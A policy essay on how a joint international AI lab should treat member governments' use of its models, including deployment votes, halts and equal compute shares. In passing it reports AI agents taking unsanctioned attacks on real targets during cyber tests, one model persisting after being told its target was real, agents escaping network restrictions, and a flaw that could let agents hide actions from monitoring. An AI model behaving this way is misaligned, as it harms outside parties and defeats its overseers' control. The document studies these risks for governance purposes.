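Not all of this applies to governments. One of Kwon and Casper's main concerns is that companies use their best models to build the next ones, so private decisions about internal use shape every later product. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) likewise singles out tasks such as AI research, model evaluation and maintaining the developer's core systems. Analysts who patch hospital software do none of these things, so on this ground their use of a model needs a vote less than use by the lab's own engineers does. On the other hand,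 a government can tap phones and stop pensions, which an AI company can't, and a capable model could make it better at both.

The claim that the users are few is true of the ten analysts. It also fits India's national cyber response team, which is testing Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* describes these tests as small and controlled. But the number of users can grow quickly. Anthropic offered Mythos to a short list of partners in April 2026, and in June it announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Once a model is on general sale, it has even more official users. Around 500 American federal, state and local bodies use Claude models, by Anthropic's own count in Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government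 AI deal*.

The number of users is also a poor measure of how much they can do. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), one analyst at Booz Allen, a US government contractor, used Mythos to review eight live systems, covering 138 code repositories, in 12 days. The company says a review of that size used to take a larger team several months.

Vetting users is a better safeguard than limiting their number, since it keeps out criminals and some careless people. But the model will make the same errors for vetted users as for anyone else, and vetted staff will probably obey if their government orders them to do something that harms outsiders.

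### Governments that answer to their own courts

The strongest part of the case against a vote is that governments can be held accountable. A benefits office that wrongly stops a payment can be taken to court, while a company that misuses a model internally may never have to explain itself to anyone. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that administrative law (the rules on how agencies decide things and how people can challenge them) could help to make AI-assisted government legitimate, provided that agencies build in the right safeguards. One difficulty is that an agency proposing a rule would also control the AI tool that explains the proposal to the public.

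Courts and parliaments don't always keep a state's use of AI in check. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines AI systems used by the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. It identifies features of these systems that expand the state's power to coerce, erode accountability and leave safeguards that are only symbolic. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often this happens in democracies. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) argues that even safeguards that work can be vulnerable, because stable, well-documented rules are easier for a later government to study from the inside and get around. A joint lab's treaty would probably outlast several governments, so the government using the lab's later models may be very different from the one that joined.

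A country's courts and voters also protect its own people rather than those of other members. Canadian voters can punish their government for misusing the model, but a nurse in Japan can't, even if a Canadian agency knew about the flaw that shut down her hospital and kept quiet. A deployment vote would give her government a say beforehand, which accountability inside Canada can't do.

A larger worry is concentrated state power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a few people, such as heads of state or military officials, could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy. One route is exclusive access, in which officials demand sole use of the newest models on security grounds and apply them to weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyber attack. A request for early access to a joint lab's model would be much like that demand. The paper assumes AI that surpasses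 top human experts in fields like these, so its concern applies less to a model that is merely good at finding bugs than to what the lab might build later.

Supporters of member access can reply that sharing a model among several governments is a remedy for concentrated power. Forethought's coup report recommends giving several independent parties access to the strongest systems. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that when several governments control a project, the others can oppose one that turns authoritarian. This is a good argument for a joint lab, but it doesn't support giving one member a head start. Sharing among governments also doesn't give access to the people who would have to resist a coup at home. Nine heads of government could each have the model while their parliaments and courts did not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that neither concentrated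 nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

### One request from a safety institute

How much outsiders are exposed depends on who uses the model, even when everything else is the same. Suppose a user asks the joint lab's new model to find the security flaws in a records program that hospitals in many countries use, and to confirm that each flaw is real. The model returns the same list whoever asks.

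A government safety institute would ask for the list to find out how good the model is. Its staff would score the list against flaws they already knew about and then delete it, so the test would not affect any hospital. The members also need the institute's results to vote sensibly, so a rule that made testing wait for the vote would be circular. New York's exception for evaluation fits this use well.

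But a test can reach outsiders too. *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests companies' models, covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AI agents (models that work through a task over many steps on their own) took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. The behaviour went on from 25 to 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the security alert.

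AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' cyber filters, so these figures aren't a failure rate for ordinary products. It also cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions. These caveats are less reassuring for a joint lab than for the public, because a member's cyber agency might well want fewer filters and a connection to real networks. AISI warns of harm from capable agents in an "internal research or privileged-access setting". It also writes of models being deployed inside labs, to trusted partners and to the public, so by its usage the analysts' accounts would be a deployment.

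Follow-up work in October made the behaviour seem less likely to be simple confusion about what was real. Mythos 5 kept trying to attack even after researchers told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the record of the incident, and it began the attack in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in between 0 and 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Differences that large would give members good reason to examine each new model before any agency used it on a live network.

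The test setup matters as much as the choice of model. AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with the model's cyber filters off. It completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs but touched no live system, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). However, a model may behave differently if it detects signs that it is in a simulation. Testers therefore have a good reason to want to use the real internet, and a joint lab's members have an equally good reason to want testers to ask them first.

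The lab would also have to check that a test meant to be sealed actually was. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems during cyber evaluations, because a mistake had left an outside firm's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on such "control incidents" on 16 October, aimed mainly at training and evaluation. A joint lab could require its members' safety institutes to report such incidents without treating every test as a deployment.

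### The same request from a cyber agency and an intelligence service

The national cyber agency would use the same list to fix hospitals' software, and the benefits could be large. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk. The organisations counted these themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. People still have to confirm each flaw and approve each repair, which slows the work but also catches some of the model's mistakes.

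Until the flaws it finds are fixed, the agency holds a list of ways into software that other countries' hospitals also run. Reporting the flaws to the software's maker would make all of these hospitals safer, while keeping the list would protect only the agency's own hospitals and endanger the others if it leaked. The agency makes this decision after it has used the model, whose answer is the same either way, so outsiders depend on a choice that the lab can't see in its logs.

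An intelligence service might want the list so that it can break into the records program and read, for example, the medical file of another country's defence minister. One model, Mythos, already seems to have both defensive and offensive users. India's cyber team is trying it out for defence, while America's National Security Agency is using it for offensive cyber operations, according to reports relayed in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026). American defence and security agencies have also reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*).

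Forethought's draft includes a promise that bears directly on use by a member's agencies. It offers members, and non-members in good standing, a commitment not to use AI, "or resulting capabilities", to breach any state's sovereignty or to persecute people at home. This is partly meant to protect the project itself. According to Forethought's note on world government, countries outside the project might steal weights, cut corners on safety or attack data centres if they feared domination, so they need credible reassurance that they won't lose their sovereignty.

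The wording is broader than it looks. "Resulting capabilities" would probably include the list of flaws, so the intelligence service couldn't avoid the promise by closing its account and using the list to break in a year later. The promise also applies to any use, whether or not the lab calls it deployment. But it would not restrict a good deal of intelligence work. A service that uses the model to translate and sort messages it already has isn't obviously violating anyone's sovereignty, and states disagree about whether spying through computers ever does. An attack that shut down the foreign hospitals would be a much clearer violation.

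Enforcement is the weak point because it requires a two-thirds vote. The United States holds 52% of the votes, so all the other members together couldn't act against an American agency that broke the promise. The United States couldn't act alone against a British or Japanese agency, but it would need only some of the other members' votes.

Hastings-Woodhouse would limit her board, as far as possible, to judging whether a use is technically safe, and leave strategy to policymakers. She concedes that the two are hard to separate when a model does forecasting or intelligence work. Experts can measure how often the model invents things, but not how a rival state will react to its forecasts. This problem would be worse in a joint lab, because a vote on an intelligence service's access is also a vote on an ally's spying. Members might refuse access because they disliked the target, even if the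 model was safe. It would be cleaner to let the deployment vote settle whether the model is fit for this kind of work and to let the sovereignty commitment rule out certain targets.

Whether or not use by a member's agencies counts as deployment, the lab must be able to refuse a powerful user. Harris and Cho describe what happened when Anthropic asked the Pentagon for exceptions covering fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The resulting litigation has had mixed results. Anthropic could at least hold to its terms and lose the customer. A joint lab would find it much harder to hold to its terms if the same government held 52% of the votes, and harder still to police its secret work for that government.

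### The same request from a health ministry

A health ministry's IT department would want the list for the same reason as the cyber agency, since it runs the records program in every public hospital in the country. If it installs a faulty repair, doctors lose access to patients' files, but these are mostly its own patients, who can complain, sue and vote. The claim that governments answer to their parliaments and courts therefore fits this user best. The claim that the users are few fits it worst, because a national health service may have hundreds of thousands of staff. The reverse is true of an intelligence service, whose users are few and closely vetted but whose work affects foreigners who can't vote in its country's elections.

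A health or benefits ministry would more often use the model to write software, answer letters or help decide claims than to look for security flaws. Some of this is fairly harmless. In a four-week pilot, 34 developers in ten Utah state agencies used Claude, and 71% of participants reported saving at least 20 hours, although the figures in Business Today come from Anthropic and nobody has checked them independently. Deciding claims is riskier, because a model that misreads a rule may get the same case wrong in every office in the country, while a caseworker who misreads it gets a few dozen cases wrong.

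Other members have little reason to care whether a foreign ministry uses the model to write letters, and requiring a two-thirds vote of governments on it would be excessive. But they do have reason to care how many people have access. Once a hundred thousand hospital staff have accounts, they can't all be vetted thoroughly, and someone will lose a password or try to sell one. If the model can help with a biological weapon, opening it to a whole health service isn't very different from opening it to the public.

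### Three possible rules

The founders could write a treaty in which all agency use counts as deployment, none does, or the answer depends on effect and control.

Counting all agency use as deployment is the simplest rule and the hardest to evade, because no member could argue that its agency was special. But it would delay the safety institute's test, whose results the voters need, and repairs to hospital systems that attackers may already be probing. It would also give large members power over small ones. On Forethought's figures, the United States could block any other member's request by itself. The United States and all the other founders together hold 67% of the equity, barely more than two-thirds, so on a full count an American request could fail if one founder objected, unless members outside the founding group supported it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests softening such a rule by approving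 internal use for some purposes and not others. Members could then vote on cyber defence in March and leave intelligence until they had seen more tests.

If no agency use counted as deployment, the vote would cover only companies and the public. The analysts, the intelligence service and the whole health ministry could all start at once. Agency access would be ordinary business, so under Forethought's draft the United States could open accounts for its own agencies and refuse them to other members' agencies. Small founders seem unlikely to agree to that, because the vote is their main protection against the largest member. Excluding agency use makes more sense for a middle-power lab, whose members' agencies could buy a comparable model from a rival.

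Under a rule based on effect and control, the lab would ask who outside the agency could be hurt, and whether the lab can see the use and stop it. The control test comes from the EU's definition of a deployer, but here it applies to the lab as well as the agency. The results differ more within each kind of use than between kinds.

| User | Could start without a vote | Would need the vote |
|---|---|---|
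| Safety institute | Tests in a simulation that the lab has checked is sealed | Tests with access to the live internet |
| Cyber agency | Searching copies of programs and reporting every flaw to the maker | Searching live networks, or keeping flaws secret |
| Intelligence service | Little beyond sorting material it already holds, on the lab's computers | Anything aimed at another country's systems, some of which the sovereignty commitment would forbid altogether |
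| Health or benefits ministry | A small pilot in which staff check every result | Nationwide use, or decisions that no person reviews |

This rule matches the purpose of the vote better than the other two, but someone other than the requesting member has to classify each request. Hastings-Woodhouse's board of technical experts could do it, or the lab's own safety staff could, though staff may find it awkward to refuse a government that pays their salaries. Members would have an incentive to describe a live search as a test. The rule would also need short deadlines, or classifying the requests could take as long as the vote.

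Under the rule, the lab could open the ten analysts' accounts before the two months were up if they searched a copy of the hospital program, sent each flaw to its maker within a fixed number of days and let the lab read the logs. These conditions would meet most of the second member's objections, since the agency couldn't hoard flaws without breaking its terms and the model wouldn't be tried first on a live hospital. The analysts would have to wait for the vote before using the model on the hospitals' running systems.

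## What happens to members' access when a halt is called

Suppose that three weeks after the lab opens the ten analysts' accounts, a tester finds that the model has been getting around its network restrictions, and the members vote for a halt. If the halt covers only training, the analysts can carry on, because using a finished model doesn't require further training. If it covers deployment, they have to stop only if their use counts as deployment. Forethought's draft treaty has no rule on members' use during a halt, but it says that development will follow a "responsible scaling policy", a safety framework of the kind that AI companies publish. The founders could settle the question in that policy, which would need two-thirds of the votes to pass.

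Even a clear rule would depend on the lab's means of enforcing it, and those shrink as the model moves closer to the agency.

### What the lab could switch off

Withholding access the lab hasn't yet granted is easy, because no agency loses a service it was relying on. But if one member's analysts already have accounts and another's request is still pending, a halt that stops only new accounts leaves the second government without the model while the first keeps using it. Members who foresee this will ask for accounts early, whether or not they have a use for them.

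Hosted access is harder to end once an agency is using it. Closing an account stops new requests, but an AI agent may already be in the middle of a task. In September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around its internet restrictions, and the run didn't stop automatically as expected. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Stopping an agent immediately can also be dangerous, for example if it is halfway through replacing a program on a hospital's server. The lab also can't take back results, so analysts who had used a model to find software flaws would keep their list and could go on using it for repairs or anything else.

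Forethought designed the kill switches in the data centres and the encrypted weights split among the founders for a time when the lab can no longer enforce its own decisions, so they would be poorly suited to an ordinary halt. A switch that shuts down a whole data centre would end hosted access for the analysts and for every other agency and paying customer that the data centre serves. To stop only ten people, the lab would do better to close their accounts.

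Together the devices could make a halt much easier to start than to end, though Forethought doesn't spell this out. If the lab stored the weights only in encrypted form, and decrypted them in the chips' working memory each time it started the model, a shutdown would erase the running copy. Restarting would then require two-thirds of the founders, six of the nine, to agree, even if a single leader had shut the model down. Any four founders could keep it off against the wishes of the other five, even if those five included the United States. A government planning to run hospital software on the model would want to know this before signing.

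A remote shutdown switch also needs a network connection to the data centre. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a project run by the US government alone, expects the data centres used for training to be air-gapped (cut off from outside networks) and concludes that this rules out a remote switch. The president would instead have to give the order to a designated person inside the project. In a joint lab, that would work badly for the eight other leaders if the person were in Virginia and American police controlled the building. A data centre that offers hosted access already has an outside connection, so a remote switch is possible there, though whoever seized the building could cut the connection.

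Neither device works on weights stored on a member's own machines. The agency has a complete copy, so it doesn't need anyone else's share of a key, and the copy runs in a government building without a kill switch. The lab could tell the agency to stop, withhold updates and refuse it the next model, but it couldn't check whether the agency had obeyed, because the agency keeps the logs. The agency could also keep fine-tuning its copy during a halt on training. The lab could have built in a lock that stops the model unless the lab renews a licence every month, but an intelligence service has the skill to attack such a lock and could do it unobserved. So if the founders want halts to apply to agencies, they have to decide that when they choose the form of access.

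### The pauses of 2026

AI companies suspended the use of frontier models several times in 2026, and one suspension directly affected government users. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners doing defensive cyber work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would turn off both models for every customer. This was the only way to comply, because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

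Anthropic made no exception for governments. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as a model meant only for vetted government cyber defenders and research partners, so the suspension cut off the users a joint lab would be most tempted to exempt. American users lost access too, although the order was aimed at foreigners, and they were the first to get it back. On 26 June the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *Fables return and fallout* describes them as "select government organizations". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still arranging with the government to restore Mythos 5 access for the wider group of partners,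 including those abroad.

A similar order could affect a joint lab without any vote of its members. Forethought would have the lab hire a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI to develop its models, and would put half the computers in the United States. An American export order to that company could cut off the British and Japanese analysts along with most of the lab's own international staff, and the American agency might regain access weeks before they did. To guard against this, the founders could promise not to use export controls to restrict one another's access, though a government that invokes national security may not feel bound by that promise.

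The reason for the order was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. As the government described it to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program's code and fix the flaws, which is almost exactly what the analysts want to do for their hospitals. Anthropic ended the dispute by training a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company concedes that the filter also flags harmless coding requests more often. If a joint lab settled a halt this way, the analysts would get their accounts back but might find that the model no longer did this work.

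After stopping the run in which the agent had escaped, OpenAI itself decided in September to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model to get answers from it, and tool use means letting it act, for example by executing code. The pause lasted 11 days, and on 1 October the company resumed training and "internal inference of our frontier models", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes the company's research settings from those in which customers use released models.

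The September pause therefore seems to have covered only OpenAI's own work. Governments needed no exemption, because an agency with an ordinary account was a customer, and customers kept their released models. Members who call their agencies' access internal use to avoid the deployment vote would risk losing that access, because a halt like OpenAI's stops internal users but not customers. The analysts would be using an unreleased model and letting it run programs to confirm that a flaw was real, which is clearly inference with tool use.

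### Whether agencies should keep what they have

Members have good reasons to want existing use to continue. A health ministry that has let a model take over its claims letters, and has moved the staff who used to write them, can't quickly go back to the old way. A cyber agency that loses the model halfway through a search for flaws in its hospitals' software knows about only some of them and has no time to find the rest before an attacker does. Business users made a similar complaint in June. Forsal.pl's *Anthropic wyłącza swoje najlepsze modele AI po wydaniu zakazu przez rząd USA* equates losing the model with losing production software, which stops client projects and costs money. But the Polish article gives no figures, and Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few users can have come to depend on it. The June suspension is therefore weaker evidence of the damage from losing access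 than of how suddenly access can end.

The cut-off is also evidence of how governments react. According to am.ee, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that it had affected customers in both countries and raised the question of technological sovereignty. Forsal.pl concluded that Europeans should pool their money in a joint project that would make them independent of American suppliers. Abecassis and colleagues want a joint lab for much the same reason. Governments that set up a lab to escape sudden cut-offs won't want its treaty to allow them, although they would at least have a vote on any cut-off by a joint lab.

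However, a model dangerous enough to halt is often just as dangerous in an agency's hands. It might be more so, because a cyber agency would probably have fewer safeguards and a connection to live networks. If members were also exempt from the halt, non-members would lose their accounts while members' intelligence services kept using a model that the lab had told everyone else was unsafe. Non-members would then have less reason to refrain from training very large models of their own.

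The strength of this objection depends on why the lab called the halt. If testers have found a way for ordinary users to get dangerous help past the safeguards, letting vetted analysts keep using the model through logged accounts adds little danger. The American government acted on roughly that view in June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it let selected American organisations back into Mythos 5 first and asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. If the model has been escaping its restrictions, however, vetting the users doesn't help, because the danger comes from the model. The analysts in the example at the start of this section should therefore stop using it.

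The governments that vote on a halt also use the models, so their own access affects how they vote. If a halt shuts down their own services, they will hesitate to call one and will hurry to end it. If it spares them, they can call one easily and leave it in place for months while the disruption falls on companies and non-members. A lab could reasonably prefer the second problem, since halting too readily is safer than halting too late. But a government that loses nothing during a halt also has little reason to pay for fixing whatever caused it.

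### Partial halts

The founders could freeze use at its current level, as a middle course between a full stop and a full exemption. The ten analysts would keep their accounts, and the lab would open no new ones and allow no new purposes. If the lab hosts the models, it could check this from its logs. The freeze would also have to cap the analysts' computing use and limit them to the systems they already search, because the same ten people could otherwise set many more agents to work. The lab couldn't enforce the freeze on weights held on an agency's own machines, because it couldn't measure use there.

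A notice period would give a ministry time to bring back staff or finish a repair. Anthropic's customers had none in June, because the order took effect immediately. Notice makes sense when the lab wants to withdraw a model that has gradually proved unreliable. If the lab fears that the ministry itself will misuse the model, a week's notice would give the ministry time to run every search it can think of. The treaty could require notice by default and let the lab skip it in an emergency, but someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency.

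Falling back to an older model is the least disruptive option for public services, and the June suspension was a rough test of it. New sessions in Anthropic's products moved to the customer's default model or to Opus 4.8, while existing Fable 5 sessions ended in errors and requests from customers' own software failed. An agency whose software sent requests automatically would have had to switch models itself. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 and several other models could find the same vulnerabilities that had caused the alarm, so the analysts might lose little on simple searches but would lose much more on the difficult flaws for which they had wanted the new model. A fallback also requires the lab to keep an old model running and its members to test their work on it occasionally. It would not help if the halt was caused by a weakness in the data centre rather than in one model.

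In August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that another model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's highest category of cyber risk, it paused only the Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. A joint lab could set similar conditions for its members, letting an agency keep its access during a halt if it accepted monitoring and isolated its systems. Intelligence services would like this least, because the lab could see what they ask.

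The lab could also halt only tool use, which would be narrower than OpenAI's September pause. The analysts could still paste in a program's code and ask the model where the flaws might be, but they would have to confirm each flaw by hand. This would slow them down a great deal without leaving the hospitals undefended, and it would remove the connection through which an escaping model could do the most harm. If the halt is called because a model gets around its restrictions, this looks like the best compromise, provided that the lab hosts the model and can take the tools away.

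### Starting and ending a halt

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff stop a training run at once. Someone would have to justify the stop within the hour, and keeping it in place would require approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. She acknowledges that an employee could use this power for sabotage, and suggests that staff could instead request a pause, which safety teams would review quickly. The risk of sabotage would be greater if a joint lab extended the power to hosted access, since an engineer on loan from one member could cut off another member's cyber agency. An hour without the model would probably do little damage unless it came during an attack.

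Ending a halt may require using the halted models. In September OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. A joint lab that banned all use during a halt would have to exempt such tests, and a member's safety institute might well ask to run some of them. An earlier suspension ended more gradually. After a model built to work alone for hours published results where it had no permission to, OpenAI stopped using it internally and later restored limited access with closer monitoring, according to ChannelNews' *OpenAI suspend un modèle après plusieurs contournements de ses garde-fous*.

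OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough to restart training. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

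Members of a joint lab would have more reason than a company's customers to demand such a check before access resumed, because the government most eager to restart might also have the most votes. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case and the board's approval before training restarted, and the founders could apply the same rule to their agencies' access. Under Forethought's current draft, a simple majority could probably end a halt, so the United States could reopen its own agency's accounts alone unless at least four other founders could withhold their shares of the key.

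## Equal access among members

In the hospital example, one member asked for ten accounts and another at once wanted ten of its own. A promise of equal access in the treaty would seem to settle that, but governments could mean at least four things by it:

- The same right to use: every member's agencies may use the lab's models for the same purposes.
- The same terms and date: every member gets the same version of a model, with the same safeguards and at the same price, from the same day.
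- The same amount of use: every member gets the same share of the lab's inference compute.
- The same practical ability to benefit: every member's agencies can turn the model's answers into comparable results, such as hospitals that are equally hard to break into.

A rule can provide any one of these without the other three. For example, a lab might write any of four rules for its members' cyber agencies, each of which provides a different one.

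| Rule | Right to use | Terms and date | Amount | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any member's agency may use the model, but the lab opens accounts as it finishes checking each agency. The American agency starts in March with 300 analysts, New Zealand's in September with six | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Every agency with an account gets the same version at the same price from 1 March, but only five members may use it for cyber defence, and nobody caps their use | Different | Same | Different | Different |
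| Each member gets 100 units of computing a month, but only the American version comes without a cyber filter, and the other members may use theirs only for civilian work | Different | Different | Same | Different |
| The lab gives weaker agencies more computing, a lower price and the right to call in its engineers, until every member fixes flaws equally fast | Different | Different | Different | Same |

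The rule in the last row deliberately treats members unequally because some agencies have far fewer people than others to confirm flaws and approve repairs. The governments paying for the extra help these agencies receive might well call the rule unfair, so a lab could more realistically promise training and shared tools than equal results.

It can be hard to define what counts as "the same version" of a model. Goldstein and Salib propose that their US-China lab build one base model and fine-tune it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. Both governments could still call this arrangement equal if the tuning changed only how the model discusses history, but not if it made one version more likely to help find software flaws.

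### Dividing 900 units of computing

A lab can easily copy a model for every member, but the chips needed to run it are limited. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the United States and China to split inference compute roughly equally. They argue that the best model in the world is of little use to a country with 10,000 times less compute than its rival, because that country could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies.

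With nine owners the formula matters even more. Take the nine founders in Forethought's draft treaty, and suppose that the lab has 900 units of inference compute to share out each month. An equal split gives each founder 100. A split by equity follows the founders' shares, which are 52 for the United States and 15 for the eight others together, or 67 in all:

- The United States gets 900 × 52/67, or about 698 units.
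- The eight others get 900 × 15/67, or about 201 units between them. That is about 25 each if they hold equal stakes.

Suppose also that one unit is enough to search one hospital program thoroughly, and that each country's hospitals run 100 programs. With 100 units, every agency finishes within the month, but an agency outside the United States with only 25 needs four months. The American agency would finish its own programs in about four days and could spend the rest of the month on software that other countries' hospitals use. It would know about flaws in those hospitals' systems long before their own agencies did.

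Splitting access by need would require someone to define need, though it sounds fairer than either formula. Abecassis and colleagues tie the cost of running models to the number of users, which suggests population as a rough measure. The founding countries have about 760 million people, 340 million of them in the United States. The table compares a split by population with the others, and with a compromise that gives each founder 40 units and divides the remaining 540 in proportion to equity.

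| Formula | United States | Japan | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Founders' equity | 698 | 25 | 25 |
| Population | 403 | 147 | 6 |
| 40 each, the rest by equity | 459 | 55 | 55 |

New Zealand would get less access under a split by population than under one by equity, although it has roughly as many kinds of hospital software to protect as Japan does. Population is a fair guide to how much access a government needs for answering letters, but a poor guide to its needs for cyber defence. A lab could use separate formulas for these two uses, or hold back some units for members under attack. But governments would then have reason to exaggerate their needs, and the agencies with the most sensitive work would be the least able to show why they needed more.

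Selling the units would avoid judging need, and a single price would at least keep the terms the same, but when computing is scarce it would mostly favour whoever could pay for the most. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought models its lab, had rules against price discrimination. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how competition in rich countries later forced Intelsat to cut its prices there, and the rules required it to cut them in poor countries too. This helped poor countries, but it was also one reason rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat, which they privatised in 2001.

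Members might also want to trade their units. New Zealand could sell 80 of its 100 units to the United States and spend the money on its hospitals, which might help its patients more than using the units would. But if all eight smaller founders did the same, the United States would end up with 740 units, more than under the equity formula. A lab that chose an equal split to stop one member from getting far ahead would have to forbid resale, or let members return unused units only to a common reserve.

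Intelsat also weighted votes by use. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes because it made the most international telephone calls. A joint lab that copied this would give the most say over releases and halts to the governments that depended most on its models, and those governments would lose the most from a halt.

### Why members would insist on equality

Each founder has to consent to the treaty, and a government that gives up developing frontier AI on its own can reasonably ask for as much access to the shared model as any other member. But the United States would give up a lead over the others, while New Zealand was never going to develop frontier AI. If access compensates members for what they give up, the argument from consent supports giving the United States more access.

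Fear of domination is a better argument for equal access. Forethought expects democracies in a joint project to insist on checks and balances because each will fear that the others could disempower it. Goldstein and Salib make a stronger claim about rivals: a country falling behind in a race for a decisive weapon has a reason to attack before the leader wins. Sharing the best model and the computing to run it removes that reason. The claim doesn't apply to a lab of allies, since New Zealand, for example, would not attack an American data centre. But allies do spy on one another and compete for contracts, and 28 times more computing, the gap under the equity formula, is a large advantage in both.

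Equal access may also be one reason states join. If they join to escape dependence on foreign suppliers, a small share that the other members could cut would leave them dependent on those members instead. Belfield relies on a different incentive, access to the advanced chips that states need for large training runs and for running models at scale. A lab could give every member access to chips without giving them equal use of its own models.

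The history of Intelsat suggests that states will sign unequal terms if their alternative is bad enough. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated the best deal they could get. In return for accepting American control, they got a promise to renegotiate, and the later agreements capped the American vote at 40%. Forethought's draft is also an interim agreement, which the parties would replace within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. That deadline protects small members only if their bargaining power hasn't shrunk by then, and it may well shrink for a country that has only a quarter of an equal share in the meantime.

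### Why some members would want tiers

The most obvious reason for unequal access is unequal contributions, and Abecassis and colleagues leave room for scaling access to contribution. A government that pays for half of a lab will find it hard to explain at home why it gets a ninth of the use. In Forethought's draft, however, a larger stake already brings more profit and more votes, so scaling access as well would reward the same contribution a third time.

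Tying access to equity would also let countries buy access. Forethought's draft reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing and lets non-founding members buy another 23% in stages. If access followed all of the equity, the United States would have 468 of the 900 units, each smaller founder would have about 17, and a non-founding country that bought 5% would have 45. Forethought encourages China to join, so if China bought 5%, the main rival of New Zealand's closest ally would have more than twice New Zealand's share.

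Members also differ in how well they protect secrets. If one agency leaks its password or loses a copy of the weights, all the members suffer, which is a strong argument for giving careless members less access. But the lab can address this by setting a common security standard, auditing members against it, and giving the full service to each member that meets it. A member that falls short can improve its security more easily than it can change its size. Clearances and secret networks would complicate the standard, but the same principle would apply.

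Some members may be rivals or even enemies. The same report on Intelsat suggests giving a small group of founders full access to the technology and a larger group of other members less, partly because of its military uses. American export rules made it hard even for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems. No government wants to give its best hacking tool to a state that hacks it. But Abecassis and colleagues argue that when members have different strategic interests, it is harder for any of them to keep the technology from everyone else. A lab that set each member's access by how much the strongest member trusted it would lose that advantage. It could instead restrict dangerous uses for all members equally.

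### Galileo

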